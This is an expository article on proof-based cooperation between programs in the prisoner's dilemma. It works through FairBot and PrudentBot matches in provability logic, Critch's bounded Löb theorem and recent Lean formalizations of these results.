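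The calculation can stop once two consecutive worlds agree on the truth value of every box. A box that is false at one world is false at all later ones, so each box changes at most once. The values at one world determine those at the next, so once two consecutive worlds agree, all later worlds agree with them. These shared values give the outcome of the match.

At world 0, □⊥ is true, so this world represents the possibility that PA is inconsistent, which PA can't refute. At world 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 is not, and at world 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 is not. PA+n rules out the worlds below n, so it proves exactly the sentences about a match that are true at every world from n onward. If PA is sound, all these systems are consistent, and the real outcome is the value that holds at every world from some point onward.

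### Four matches worked by hand

In these tables T means true and F means false. A sentence such as FB(PB) is true when the agent named first cooperates. For two separately written FairBots, FB₁ and FB₂, the equations give:

| World | FB₁(FB₂) | FB₂(FB₁) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T |
| 1 | T | T |
| 2 | T | T |
| 3 | T | T |

Both cooperate at every world, so PA itself proves that they cooperate. The table also shows why two FairBots don't defect, although mutual defection looks just as self-consistent. They cooperate at world 0 because every box is true there, and FairBot cooperates when its box is true.

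For PrudentBot against FairBot, the equations are

- PB(FB) ↔ □FB(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB))
- FB(PB) ↔ □PB(FB)
- FB(DB) ↔ □⊥

The last equation holds because PA proves that DefectBot defects. A proof that it cooperates would therefore make PA inconsistent.

| World | FB(DB) | ¬□⊥ → ¬FB(DB) | PB(FB) | FB(PB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | T | T | T |
| 2 | F | T | T | T |
| 3 | F | T | T | T |

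At world 0 FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot, because an inconsistent PA proves everything. PrudentBot's check still succeeds at every world, because the condition ¬□⊥ excludes world 0 from it, and PA proves that both agents cooperate.

Now let PB′ be a version of PrudentBot that runs the check in PA instead of PA+1. Its definition is PB′(X) ↔ □X(PB′) ∧ □¬X(DB). Barasz and colleagues remark that such an agent no longer cooperates with itself. It also fails to cooperate with FairBot:

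| World | FB(DB) | □¬FB(DB) | □FB(PB′) | PB′(FB) | FB(PB′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T | F | T |
| 2 | F | F | T | F | F |
| 3 | F | F | F | F | F |

FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0, so the check fails from world 1 onward and PB′ defects. One world later, FairBot also defects. At world 3 every box is false, and nothing changes after that. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem gives the same result directly. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot only if PA is inconsistent, so □¬FB(DB) would mean that PA proves its own consistency.

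Against CooperateBot (CB), PrudentBot's first condition always holds, and its action depends entirely on the check:

| World | □⊥ | ¬□⊥ → ¬CB(DB) | PB(CB) | CB(PB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | T | T | T | T |
| 1 | F | F | T | T |
| 2 | F | F | F | T |
| 3 | F | F | F | T |

At world 1 PrudentBot still cooperates with CooperateBot, because PA+1 is inconsistent there and so "proves" that CooperateBot defects against DefectBot. From world 2 onward PrudentBot defects. PA+2 therefore proves that PrudentBot takes advantage of CooperateBot, as the paper says, and no weaker system in the series does.

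LaVictoire and colleagues note that for any two of the agents in their paper, some PA+n settles what they do against each other. The same calculation finds the weakest such system for each match:

| Match | Outcome | Weakest system that proves it |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot and FairBot | C, C | PA |
| FairBot and CooperateBot | C, C | PA |
| FairBot and DefectBot | D, D | PA+1 |
| PrudentBot and PrudentBot | C, C | PA |
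| PrudentBot and FairBot | C, C | PA |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | D, C | PA+2 |
| PrudentBot and DefectBot | D, D | PA+1 |
| PB′ and FairBot | D, D | PA+2 |

The matches that end in mutual cooperation need no assumption about PA, because the proofs the agents need in order to cooperate exist. The other matches require PA to be consistent where the table has PA+1, and PA+1 to be consistent too where it has PA+2. If PA+1 were inconsistent, PrudentBot would cooperate with CooperateBot.

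The same method also answers a question in the online discussion *Is there only one FairBot?*. A contributor who worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude considered agents of rank 0 whose formulas have no box inside another box. Such an agent can take account of whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates, whether PA proves that it defects, and whether PA is inconsistent. Only four combinations of these facts are possible:

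- PA is inconsistent and proves both.
- PA proves only that the opponent cooperates.
- PA proves only that the opponent defects.
- PA proves neither.

An unexploitable agent must defect whenever PA is consistent and does not prove that the opponent cooperates, because the opponent may then be defecting. This leaves four possible agents, of which only FairBot cooperates with itself.

Once boxes can be nested, FairBot is no longer the only agent of its kind. Another agent, whose formula has □□ where FairBot's has □, cooperates if PA proves that PA proves that the opponent cooperates. It cooperates with itself by Löb's theorem, and if PA is sound, no opponent can exploit it. But PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot, defects against this agent. The new agent cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ is true, which means that PA+1 is inconsistent. For the agent to pass PrudentBot's check,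 PA+1 would therefore have to prove its own consistency. A PrudentBot that ran the check in PA+2 would cooperate with the new agent, which illustrates the paper's point that a stronger check lets PrudentBot cooperate with more agents.

### What the solver's answers depend on

Solovay's theorem and the completeness of GL for finite trees connect the values on the chain with what PA proves. The solver also relies on the fact that equations in which every letter stands inside a box have a solution, and that PA proves any two solutions equivalent. Barasz and colleagues take this result from a survey by the logician Per Lindström. They use it with the easier half of Solovay's theorem, which says that if GL proves a formula, PA proves its translations, to show that PA proves each match equivalent to a formula without letters.

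This mathematics is now better checked than the program that relies on it. Foundation contains a proof of Solovay's theorem, and *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2023) gives a machine-checked proof of completeness in the proof assistant HOL Light.

Someone also has to encode the agents, turning a description such as "PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot" into a formula. Leaving out "¬□⊥ →" turns PrudentBot into PB′ and changes the outcome against FairBot from mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A perfect solver would compute either match correctly, but it would not detect that the wrong agent had been encoded.

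Finally, one has to trust the Haskell code and the compiler. When MIRI researchers later extended the program to agents that follow a different decision procedure, they wrote the code quickly and gave no guarantee that it was correct. Its output contradicted a result they thought they had proved on a whiteboard, and when they rechecked the proof, they found a mistake. An unverified program can still be useful evidence, because it is unlikely to repeat the mistakes in a paper proof.

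Little depends on the Haskell code for the matches in the paper, because a reader can work out each of the tables above in a few minutes. For larger matches, one could replace the program with a prover for GL built inside a proof assistant, such as the prototype that Maggesi and Perini Brogi describe. For two FairBots, the prover would have to prove that A and B follow from the equations A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A together with the statement that both equations are provable. One would then no longer have to trust the Haskell code or its compiler, but would still have to trust the encoding of the agents.

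The solver handles one match at a time, so it can't have checked the theorem about rank 0, which covers infinitely many agents. For the same reason, it can't check unexploitability.

Checking FairBot-like agents against every modal opponent could still miss a way to exploit them. The paper's example is JustBot, which cooperates with X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot follows the same rule, so the two agents act alike against every opponent. But an opponent that reads source code could cooperate only with FairBot's exact code. PA proves that this opponent cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, and it defects against JustBot. Modal agents can't distinguish JustBot from FairBot, so a solver that plays only modal agents would never find this weakness.

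At least one general claim in the paper is not fully proved there and cannot be checked by the solver. It concerns WaitFairBot, a family of agents with one member for each number K. The agent with number K cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with that agent. The paper claims that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot will fail to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. It uses this claim to argue that no modal agent can respond well to every opponent, since each modal agent reasons only up to some level of the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on. The full proof was too long for the section, so a footnote sketches the steps. The solver can test the claim for a given agent and a given K, but it would not detect a gap in the general argument.

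### Berns's Lean library

A proof assistant can handle general claims like these. A. M. Berns's Lean 4 library *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) includes a part called ModalAgents, which according to Duclaux and colleagues mechanizes the modal agents of the 2014 paper. They call it the closest earlier work to their own formalization, citing a version they accessed on 7 September 2026. In a one-sentence comparison, they write that ModalAgents has no proof lengths, evaluator or transparency because it uses provability without a limit on length. They use "evaluator" to mean a formal account of what a program does when it runs, and "transparency" to mean their model of agents that know only part of each other's code.

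No other description of the library was found as of December 2026. The sentence by Duclaux and colleagues establishes that someone has put the modal agents into Lean, but not which of the 2014 theorems are proved there, whether those proofs use added axioms, or whether the library contains other results from agent foundations.

It also leaves open whether the agents in ModalAgents are formulas of arithmetic or only formulas of GL, which affects what theorems about them mean. If they are formulas of GL, a proof that FairBot cooperates with itself needs little more than the short argument given earlier, with Löb's theorem as an axiom of the logic. Its kernel-checked content would be close to that of the FairBot theorem in the Agda paper *Löb's Theorem*. The outcomes in the tables and the theorem about rank 0 could also be stated naturally in GL. But a statement about every opponent would cover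 only opponents that GL can describe, and JustBot would count as unexploitable.

If the agents are formulas of arithmetic, as in the 2014 paper, the library must include a formal definition of PA, a provability predicate, the diagonal lemma and Löb's theorem for PA. Foundation contains all of these, so the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself should again be short, and one could state unexploitability for arbitrary opponents.

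The soundness of PA would then no longer be a separate assumption. In Lean, one can define the natural numbers, prove that they satisfy PA's axioms, and conclude that every theorem of PA is true of them. Duclaux and colleagues prove soundness this way for the system their agents use, which is PA with one additional axiom about the names of the two actions. The consistency of PA+1 and PA+2 follows in the same way. A Lean theorem that no opponent can exploit FairBot could therefore be unconditional, whereas the paper has to assume that PA is sound. But this would not help someone who doubts that PA is sound, because Lean's logic assumes much more than PA does.

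## The parametric bounded Löb theorem

No computer can run the agents of the 2014 papers. FairBot should defect when there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, but in that case a search through all proofs never ends. The simplest way to guarantee an answer is to limit the length of the proofs searched. DupocBot(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

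In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Critch proved that two copies of this agent, which he called FairBot_k, cooperate once k is large enough. Critch, then at MIRI, looked for such a result partly because Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2014 paper, thought one should exist. The proof uses a version of Löb's theorem in which every box carries a limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues have checked a version of that theorem in Lean for one system of arithmetic.

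### Why people expect two bounded FairBots to defect

If k is 10, no proof fits and both copies defect. If k is 10^100, which is Critch's example, both cooperate. Defection can seem inevitable even then, because each copy cooperates only after finding a proof that the other one does, and nothing in the code lets either of them go first. Both searches would then run to the limit and fail. Critch reports that the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked all predicted defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. His own first answer was wrong too. Critch and colleagues later asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks. After five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

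Most of them were thinking of a regress in which one copy would have to prove that the other proves that the first proves, and so on without end. A proof of cooperation can avoid retracing the other program's search by combining a sentence that refers to itself with the general fact that a search up to k symbols finds any proof of at most k symbols.

Both copies cooperate if a short enough proof of cooperation exists, and both defect if none does. Either outcome would be consistent, but the program is deterministic and its search is finite, so only one can occur, and which one depends on what proofs exist. In a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch concluded that "infinite computational resources are not to blame for the weirdness" of agents that reason this way.

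### Why the theorem needs a parameter

Let p be the sentence that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its copy. The program's definition shows that □_k p → p. The ordinary form of Löb's theorem requires □p → p, which is stronger because it also covers proofs too long for the program to find.

Löb's theorem fails for □_k when k is fixed. For any fixed k and any sentence φ, PA proves □_k φ → φ, because there are only finitely many candidate proofs of at most k symbols. If one of them proves φ, then PA proves φ and therefore the implication. If none does, PA can prove that □_k φ is false by checking every candidate. This works even when φ is 0 = 1, so if PA proved φ whenever it proved □_k φ → φ, it would be inconsistent.

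Critch solves this by letting k vary and requiring a single proof that covers every k. PA can check any particular finite list of candidates, but a proof for all k cannot rely on checking such a list.

### The statement and its assumptions

Critch considers a proof system T, for example PA with a few conveniences, and measures a proof by the number of characters it takes to write out. He assumes the following:

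- T can represent every computable function.
- T can write the number k with about lg k symbols, where lg is the logarithm to base 2. Textbook PA writes k as a 0 with k successor symbols in front, so any proof that mentioned k would already be longer than k.
- Proofs in T can define abbreviations and expand them later, so a long expression needs to appear only once.
- There is a computable function E, the *proof expansion function*, that limits the cost of verifying a proof. If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then □_k φ has one of at most E(k) symbols. T must also prove this about itself: □_k φ → □_{E(k)} □_k φ.

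The theorem then says:

*Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable, and let f be a computable function that eventually exceeds every constant multiple of E(c lg k), for every constant c. If T proves that □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) for all k, then there is a number k̂ such that T proves that p(k) holds for all k > k̂.*

T only needs to prove the implication for all k above some k₁. For two copies of DupocBot(k), f(k) is k, and the implication follows from the program's definition. If p(k) is 0 = 1 for every k, the implication for all k amounts to T's consistency, and the result is again Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

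E determines how restrictive the condition on f is. Critch expected E to be linear for real theorem provers, because checking a line of a proof mostly involves comparing strings. If E is linear, f only has to outgrow every multiple of lg k, as (lg k)² does. According to Critch and colleagues, the journal version of the paper, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (2019), still allows E to be any increasing computable function. Their 2022 restatement assumes that E is linear.

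### The proof, with lengths

The proof follows the eleven-line proof of Löb's theorem, with lengths on the boxes. It uses a bounded version of each derivability condition and one additional rule:

- *Bounded necessitation.* If φ has a proof of at most k symbols, then T proves □_k φ.
- *Implication distribution.* □_a(φ → ψ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+c} ψ). To get a proof of ψ, one joins the two given proofs and adds a few lines. Abbreviations keep the extra length c constant, however long φ and ψ are.
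- *Bounded inner necessitation.* □_k φ → □_{E(k)} □_k φ, from the list of assumptions.
- *Quantifier distribution.* Given a proof of N symbols that φ(k) holds for all k, one can substitute a particular number K at the end. This gives a proof of φ(K) with at most 2N + lg K symbols, plus a constant.

The logarithms come from the last rule. Since N does not depend on k, a single general proof yields, for each instance, a proof of length at most a constant times lg k, written O(lg k).

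Critch next chooses two intermediate lengths, g(k) and h(k), so that g outgrows lg k, h outgrows E(g(k)), and f outgrows h. The growth condition on f ensures that such g and h exist. A version of the diagonal lemma with a free variable then gives a formula ψ(k) equivalent to "if ψ(k) has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". In the table, g, h and f stand for g(k), h(k) and f(k), and every line is a theorem of T.

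| | Theorem of T | For | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | all k | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □_{O(lg k)} (ψ(k) → (□_g ψ(k) → p(k))) | all k | line 1, bounded necessitation, quantifier distribution |
| 3 | □_g ψ(k) → □_{g+O(lg k)} (□_g ψ(k) → p(k)) | all k | line 2, implication distribution |
| 4 | □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_{g+h+O(lg k)} p(k)) | all k | line 3, implication distribution |
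| 5 | □_g ψ(k) → (□_h □_g ψ(k) → □_f p(k)) | k > k₁ | g + h + O(lg k) is now below f |
| 6 | □_g ψ(k) → □_h □_g ψ(k) | k > k₂ | bounded inner necessitation; E(g) is now below h |
| 7 | □_g ψ(k) → p(k) | k > k₂ | lines 5 and 6, hypothesis of the theorem |
| 8 | ψ(k) | k > k₂ | lines 1 and 7 |
| 9 | □_{O(lg k)} ψ(k) | k > k₂ | line 8, bounded necessitation, quantifier distribution |
| 10 | □_g ψ(k) | k > k̂ | O(lg k) is now below g |
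| 11 | p(k) | k > k̂ | lines 7 and 10 |

The threshold rises at lines 5, 6 and 10, each time because one length has to exceed another. Critch picks k₂ at least as large as k₁, and k̂ at least as large as k₂. At line 10, the constant inside O(lg k) depends on how many symbols it takes to write out the proof up to line 8. Critch does not write out that proof, so his argument shows that k̂ exists without giving its value.

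### Agents with different limits

The theorem covers two copies of DupocBot with the same proof-length limit k. If the limits differ, cooperation can fail for a reason unrelated to Löb's theorem. A proof that DupocBot(m) cooperates has to mention that program, whose code contains the number m and is therefore at least about lg m symbols long. When lg m is larger than n, the sentence DupocBot(n) has to prove is longer than its limit, so it defects.

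Critch therefore lets an agent search further when its opponent's code is longer. Let G be an increasing function and ℓ the length of the opponent's source code. An agent A_k is *G-fair* if T proves

□_{k+G(ℓ)} [the opponent cooperates with A_k] → A_k cooperates with the opponent.

His second main theorem is that if G grows fast enough, then for any two G-fair agents A and B there is a threshold r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both above r. The two agents can come from different programmers and need not share any code.

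In the proof, p(k) is the claim that A_m and B_n cooperate for all m and n above k. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols. Substituting specific m and n gives a proof of about 4f(k) + 2 lg m + lg n symbols that those two agents cooperate. The allowance G is large enough for both agents to find this proof, so both cooperate. This establishes □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), and the bounded Löb theorem then gives p(k) for all large enough k.

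G-fairness is a weak requirement. A G-fair agent must cooperate if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates, but it may also cooperate without one, so CooperateBot is G-fair. PrudentBot's design does not meet the requirement, because PrudentBot also needs a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. An agent that is both G-fair and unexploitable, such as DupocBot with the longer search, gets the benefit of Critch's theorem without CooperateBot's risk of exploitation.

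### The system that the Lean proof uses

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that satisfies his assumptions. For their machine-checked proof, Duclaux and colleagues chose one system, which they call S, and proved that it has the properties they needed. They could have kept Critch's assumptions as hypotheses, but the result would then have been conditional on them.

S is PA with two extra constants, c_C and c_D, for the actions cooperate and defect. Its only new axiom says that one of the constants is 0 and the other is 1, without saying which is which:

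(c_C = 0 ∧ c_D = 1) ∨ (c_C = 1 ∧ c_D = 0).

S also includes this axiom with the two constants swapped, so swapping c_C and c_D throughout a proof gives another proof of the same length. One of the matches in the next section depends on this symmetry, but the bounded Löb theorem does not.

Proofs in S are trees. Each node holds a finite set of formulas, read as the claim that at least one of them is true, and fixed rules connect each node to the ones above it. Each node adds one to the proof's length, plus the number of symbols in its formulas. When a step proves that something exists by naming an example, the symbols in the name count as well. With this measure, only finitely many proofs have length at most k, so a search up to k is finite, and every proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves.

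The theorem that Lean has checked reads:

*Let φ[k] be a formula of S with one free variable. If S proves that □_k φ[k] → φ[k] for all k > k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that for every k > k₂, φ[k] has a proof in S of at most k symbols.*

Applying the theorem to DupocBot requires a proof in S that □_k φ[k] → φ[k], where φ[k] says that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself. Duclaux and colleagues do not write out this proof. They get it from Gödel's completeness theorem, as *Foundation* did for the derivability conditions.

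### Bounded inner necessitation

S easily meets the first two of Critch's assumptions. It can represent every computable function because it extends PA, and it can write k briefly without abbreviations because Duclaux and colleagues use binary numerals. The remaining assumption concerns how much work it takes to verify a proof.

Proving bounded inner necessitation requires describing how S would verify an arbitrary proof node by node and count its symbols, and then bounding the length of that verification. This is the hard third derivability condition again, with the added work of counting.

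The 2022 paper assumes that the verification is longer than the original proof by at most a constant factor. In S, Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. If its leading coefficient were 1, verifying a 100-symbol proof could take up to 100^16 = 10^32 symbols.

The weaker bound is still enough because the argument applies it only to very short proofs. The table above uses inner necessitation only at line 6, on proofs of length g(k). When f(k) = k, g(k) can be (lg k)². Its sixteenth power is (lg k)^32, and k eventually exceeds any fixed power of lg k. The proof would fail with an exponential bound, since 2^(c lg k) equals k^c, which is not below k once c is 1 or more. Critch's 2016 theorem allows any E that f can outgrow, so it already allowed a polynomial of degree 16, but the simplified version from 2022 did not.

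A higher degree raises the threshold. With a linear cost E(n) = n, the requirement that E(g(k)) be below k becomes (lg k)² < k, which is true for every k above 16. With E(n) = n^16, it becomes (lg k)^32 < k, which is permanently true only after k passes 2^256, or about 10^77. Including the constants from the real proof would make both thresholds larger.

### Size, authorship and trusted definitions

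The checked development contains about 11,000 theorems and lemmas in 159,000 lines of Lean. It took about two months, with changes recorded on 23 days. Bounded inner necessitation takes up 96,000 lines, or 60% of the total, and work on it was logged on only five days. That is about 19,000 lines a day, far more than people could write by hand.

Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable models wrote most of the code, though the paper gives no percentage. Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall architecture. Since the development has no gaps and no added axioms, the bounded Löb theorem for S is unconditional.

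These are the ten definitions in the trusted base:

| Definition | What it fixes |
|---|---|
| Language and theory | arithmetic with the two action constants and their axiom |
| Proof length | how many symbols a proof has |
| The box | □_k as a formula of arithmetic |
| Program codes | which number stands for which program |
| Names of programs | how a sentence refers to a program |
| Names of formulas | how a sentence refers to a formula inside a box |
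| Templates | how a program's hypothesis becomes a formula with open slots |
| The guard | the sentence whose proof a program searches for |
| Substitution | how simulated programs refer to the players of the actual match |
| The evaluator | what a program plays |

The bounded Löb theorem, as the paper states it, uses only the first three definitions. The result that DupocBot cooperates with itself is also about programs, so it depends on the definitions further down the list. A reader who wants to check only the logic therefore has much less to read. The code includes a file that restates all ten definitions for the ordinary natural numbers, and Lean's compiler checks that the restatements match the originals.

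Formal definitions also remove small ambiguities. Critch defines □_n φ with a formula that requires a proof of fewer than n characters, but in the next sentence paraphrases it as "n or fewer". His theorem holds either way. Duclaux and colleagues use "at most k" in their Lean definition.

### The checked theorem and Critch's original

| | Critch, on paper | Duclaux and colleagues, in Lean |
|---|---|---|
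| Proof system | any that meets the assumptions | S only |
| Length of a proof | characters of text, with abbreviations | symbols in a proof tree, without abbreviations |
| Limit in the hypothesis | f(k), for any f that grows fast enough | k |
| Cost of verifying a proof | assumed to be at most E | proved to be at most a polynomial of degree 16 |
| Conclusion | T proves one general statement, p(k) for all k > k̂ | for each k > k₂, φ[k] has a proof of at most k symbols |
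| Threshold | exists | exists |
| G-fair agents | theorem proved | not among the main Lean results listed in the paper |

The checked theorem's conclusion is weaker than Critch's. One can prove each instance from Critch's general statement by substituting k, which takes O(lg k) symbols, fewer than k when k is large. But separate proofs of all the instances do not necessarily combine into one proof of the general statement. The checked theorem is still exactly what the agents need, because DupocBot(k) searches for a proof of one instance, with at most k symbols.

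**The length function.** The Lean theorem limits proof length to k, where Critch's theorem uses f(k). This makes no difference for two copies of DupocBot. Some of the 2022 results use half of k, and regrouping the instances should recover that case, for example by letting φ[j] cover p(3j), p(3j + 1) and p(3j + 2) together. But the checked theorem does not cover a limit as low as (lg k)².

Fixing the limit at k does avoid two problems with the general version. One is that f must provably outgrow the other lengths. At line 5, T must prove that g + h + O(lg k) is below f(k), and T may not prove this even if it is true. Suppose f(k) is k if no proof of 0 = 1 has at most k symbols, and 0 otherwise. If T is consistent, f(k) equals k for every k, so f grows fast enough. Yet T can prove that 0 = 1 has no proof of at most f(k) symbols, because either f(k) is k and there is no proof of that length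 or less, or f(k) is 0 and no proof is that short. The hypothesis of Critch's theorem therefore holds when p(k) is 0 = 1, and the conclusion would be that T proves 0 = 1. The theorem needs the additional condition that T can prove the growth of f from the formula that defines it. Any ordinary definition of a function like k or (lg k)² meets this condition.

The other problem is that the 2022 paper's notation requires only that f(k) exceed c lg k for *some* positive constant c, which is too weak for a system like S. Writing k takes at least about lg k symbols, so if f(k) is half of lg k, no proof of a sentence that mentions k can fit in f(k) symbols. The hypothesis is then trivially true, even if p(k) is the false statement k ≠ k. Every application in that paper has f(k) equal to k or to half of k, so this does not affect its results.

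**G-fair agents.** Critch's theorem about them is not on the list of main Lean results, and it would not follow directly from the checked theorem in a useful form. His proof uses a limit f that grows more slowly than k, and it requires G(ℓ) to exceed 6f(2^ℓ). The choice of f therefore determines how much further an agent has to search when its opponent's code is longer. For an opponent with 1,000 characters of code, the additional search is roughly as follows:

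| Cost of verifying a proof | Limit f(k) | Requirement on G(ℓ) | When ℓ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | (lg k)² | above 6ℓ² | 6 × 10^6 symbols |
| polynomial of degree 16 | (lg k)^17 | above 6ℓ^17 | 6 × 10^51 symbols |
| polynomial of degree 16 | k, as in the checked theorem | above 6 × 2^ℓ | 6 × 10^301 symbols |

The last row assumes that Critch's argument still works when f(k) = k, and it appears to. A machine-checked theorem about G-fair agents with search lengths close to those Critch had in mind would need both the general form of the bounded Löb theorem and a much more efficient way for S to verify proofs. Duclaux and colleagues know of no earlier mechanization of agents with limited proof search, so the G-fairness theorem probably still has only Critch's pen-and-paper proof.

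Neither version computes the threshold. In the Lean development, working out a few constants would not be enough, because the threshold depends on the length of a proof that the completeness theorem only shows to exist. It is now certain that DupocBot(k) cooperates with itself for all large enough k, but the theorem doesn't establish whether 10^100 is large enough. The smallest k that works may be far below any threshold one could extract from the general argument, since one reasonably short proof for the two programs is enough. Critch and colleagues list the systematic tracking of proof lengths as an open problem. They suggest that a solution would make it possible to extend the 2014 Haskell solver to report how long each agent has to search.

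## Matches between agents with limited proof search

The bounded Löb theorem shows what DupocBot does against a copy of itself, but other matches need other arguments. Critch and colleagues posed ten open problems in 2022, and three of them only require finding the outcome of one game between two programs a few lines long. Each of these programs searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, of some statement and picks its action according to whether it finds one.

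| Agent | Searches for a proof that | Proof found | No proof found |
|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot | the opponent cooperates | C | D |
| CupodBot | the opponent defects | D | C |
| CIMCIC | if CIMCIC cooperates, so does the opponent | C | D |
| DIMCID | if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects | D | C |
| DIMDID | if DIMDID defects, so does the opponent | D | C |

The names abbreviate the agents' rules. CupodBot is "cooperate unless proof of defection", and DIMCID is "defect if my cooperation implies defection". The first four agents come from the 2022 paper, and Duclaux and colleagues added DIMDID.

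### What Critch and colleagues left open

The three unsolved matches were DupocBot against CupodBot (Problem 3), CupodBot against CIMCIC (Problem 5) and DupocBot against DIMCID (Problem 6). In each, one agent's search may end without finding a proof, and the other agent's action may depend on whether it can prove that the search fails. The bounded Löb theorem shows that certain searches succeed but gives no direct way to reason about failed ones.

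Problem 9 is whether PrudentBot has a version with limited search. In a population of programs, such an agent would exploit CooperateBots and might drive them out, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. Problem 10 is to build an agent for a game with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defection. The agent should cooperate if it can prove mutual cooperation, otherwise defect if it can prove mutual defection, and otherwise encroach. Here too, a proof about the agent's defection must account for an earlier failed search.

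The remaining problems are less about particular matches. Problem 1 is to prove Löb's theorem using a proof that refers to itself as a whole, in place of the diagonal sentence. Problem 2 is to determine when a population that contains DupocBots will evolve until every agent rewards cooperation that others can easily verify. Problems 7 and 8 are about tracking proof lengths and adding them to the Haskell solver.

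Problem 4 is a practical one, because a DupocBot that tries all strings in alphabetical order would never finish. The theorem about its self-cooperation does not depend on the search order, and if both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a version with a sensible search, written in a proof assistant, could do this on an ordinary computer. The Lean work described below does not test the conjecture, because it proves what the programs do without running them.

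### Two Lean libraries

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), describes a Lean library of nine programs. These make 45 pairings, counting each program's match with its own copy, and the library has 45 outcome theorems. People wrote the proofs, and Lean checked them. The paper also describes an automated pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into checked theorems about its outcomes. The pipeline re-proved 40 of the 45 theorems on its own.

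Duclaux and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cover twelve programs in 78 pairings. They believe theirs is the first mechanization of open-source game theory with limited resources. The workshop paper claims the first Lean 4 formalization of proof-based open-source game theory, and its agents also have limited searches. As worded, the two claims conflict unless both papers come from one project. The work is similar, since both use language-model agents to prove outcome theorems and then compute equilibria from the checked outcomes. But the November paper does not cite the workshop paper, and no full text or author list for the workshop paper had been found as of December 2026.

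The assumptions behind the 45 theorems are therefore unknown. The theorems may rest on a concrete proof system like S, or they may take the necessary facts about proof search as axioms, which would make them conditional on those facts. The rest of this section uses the November results, whose assumptions are public.

### Soundness, completeness and Löb's theorem

The easiest matches to analyze are those where an agent searches for a proof of a false statement. S is sound, so a false statement has no proof of any length. Against DefectBot, DupocBot searches for a proof that DefectBot cooperates, finds none and defects. The outcome is (D, D) for every k, and proving this requires no estimate of proof lengths.

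If the statement is true, one must show that it has a proof short enough to find. In DupocBot's match against CooperateBot, for example, the sentence "for every k, CooperateBot cooperates with DupocBot(k)" holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms of S. By Gödel's completeness theorem, S therefore has a proof of it, of some fixed length. Substituting a particular k adds only O(lg k) symbols, so DupocBot(k) finds the proof for all large enough k, and both cooperate.

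Neither argument works when the truth of the statement depends on the search itself, so these cases need the bounded Löb theorem. CupodBot against its own copy is an example. CupodBot cooperates by default and defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it never takes advantage of a cooperator. If there is a proof of at most k symbols that CupodBot(k) defects against its copy, both copies find it and defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, such a proof therefore exists for all large k, and the outcome is (D, D). Two DupocBots cooperate, although they defect by default and look less friendly than CupodBot. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to open their inner workings to one another should first move from CupodBot-like policies to DupocBot-like ones.

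The same theorem shows that DupocBot and CIMCIC cooperate with each other. The 2022 paper again uses the bounded Löb theorem to show that CIMCIC cooperates with its own copy, but the theorem is not needed there, because CIMCIC only has to prove "if CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC, then CIMCIC cooperates with CIMCIC", which is a tautology.

### DIMCID always defects

DIMCID is meant to pre-empt exploitation by defecting whenever its cooperation would meet with defection. Example 5.3(a) in the 2022 paper, rated easy, is its match against CooperateBot, and a footnote gives the outcome as (C, C). The reasoning seems obvious. CooperateBot never defects, so DIMCID should find no proof that its cooperation would meet with defection.

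Duclaux and colleagues prove that this answer is wrong. In logic, "if A then B" is also true whenever A is false. DIMCID can therefore establish "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects" by establishing that DIMCID does not cooperate. Fix an opponent, and let p mean that DIMCID(k) defects against it and q that the opponent defects. The statement DIMCID searches for, ¬p → q, is equivalent to p ∨ q. Then:

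1. □_k(p ∨ q) → p, because DIMCID defects if it finds the proof.
2. p → (p ∨ q), by logic.
3. □_k(p ∨ q) → (p ∨ q), from lines 1 and 2.
4. For all large k, p ∨ q has a proof of at most k symbols, by the bounded Löb theorem.
5. DIMCID finds that proof and defects.

Nothing in these lines depends on q, so DIMCID exploits any opponent that cooperates, including CooperateBot. CIMCIC also searches for a proof of a conditional, but it avoids this self-fulfilling defection. A proof that CIMCIC defects would establish its conditional and make it cooperate.

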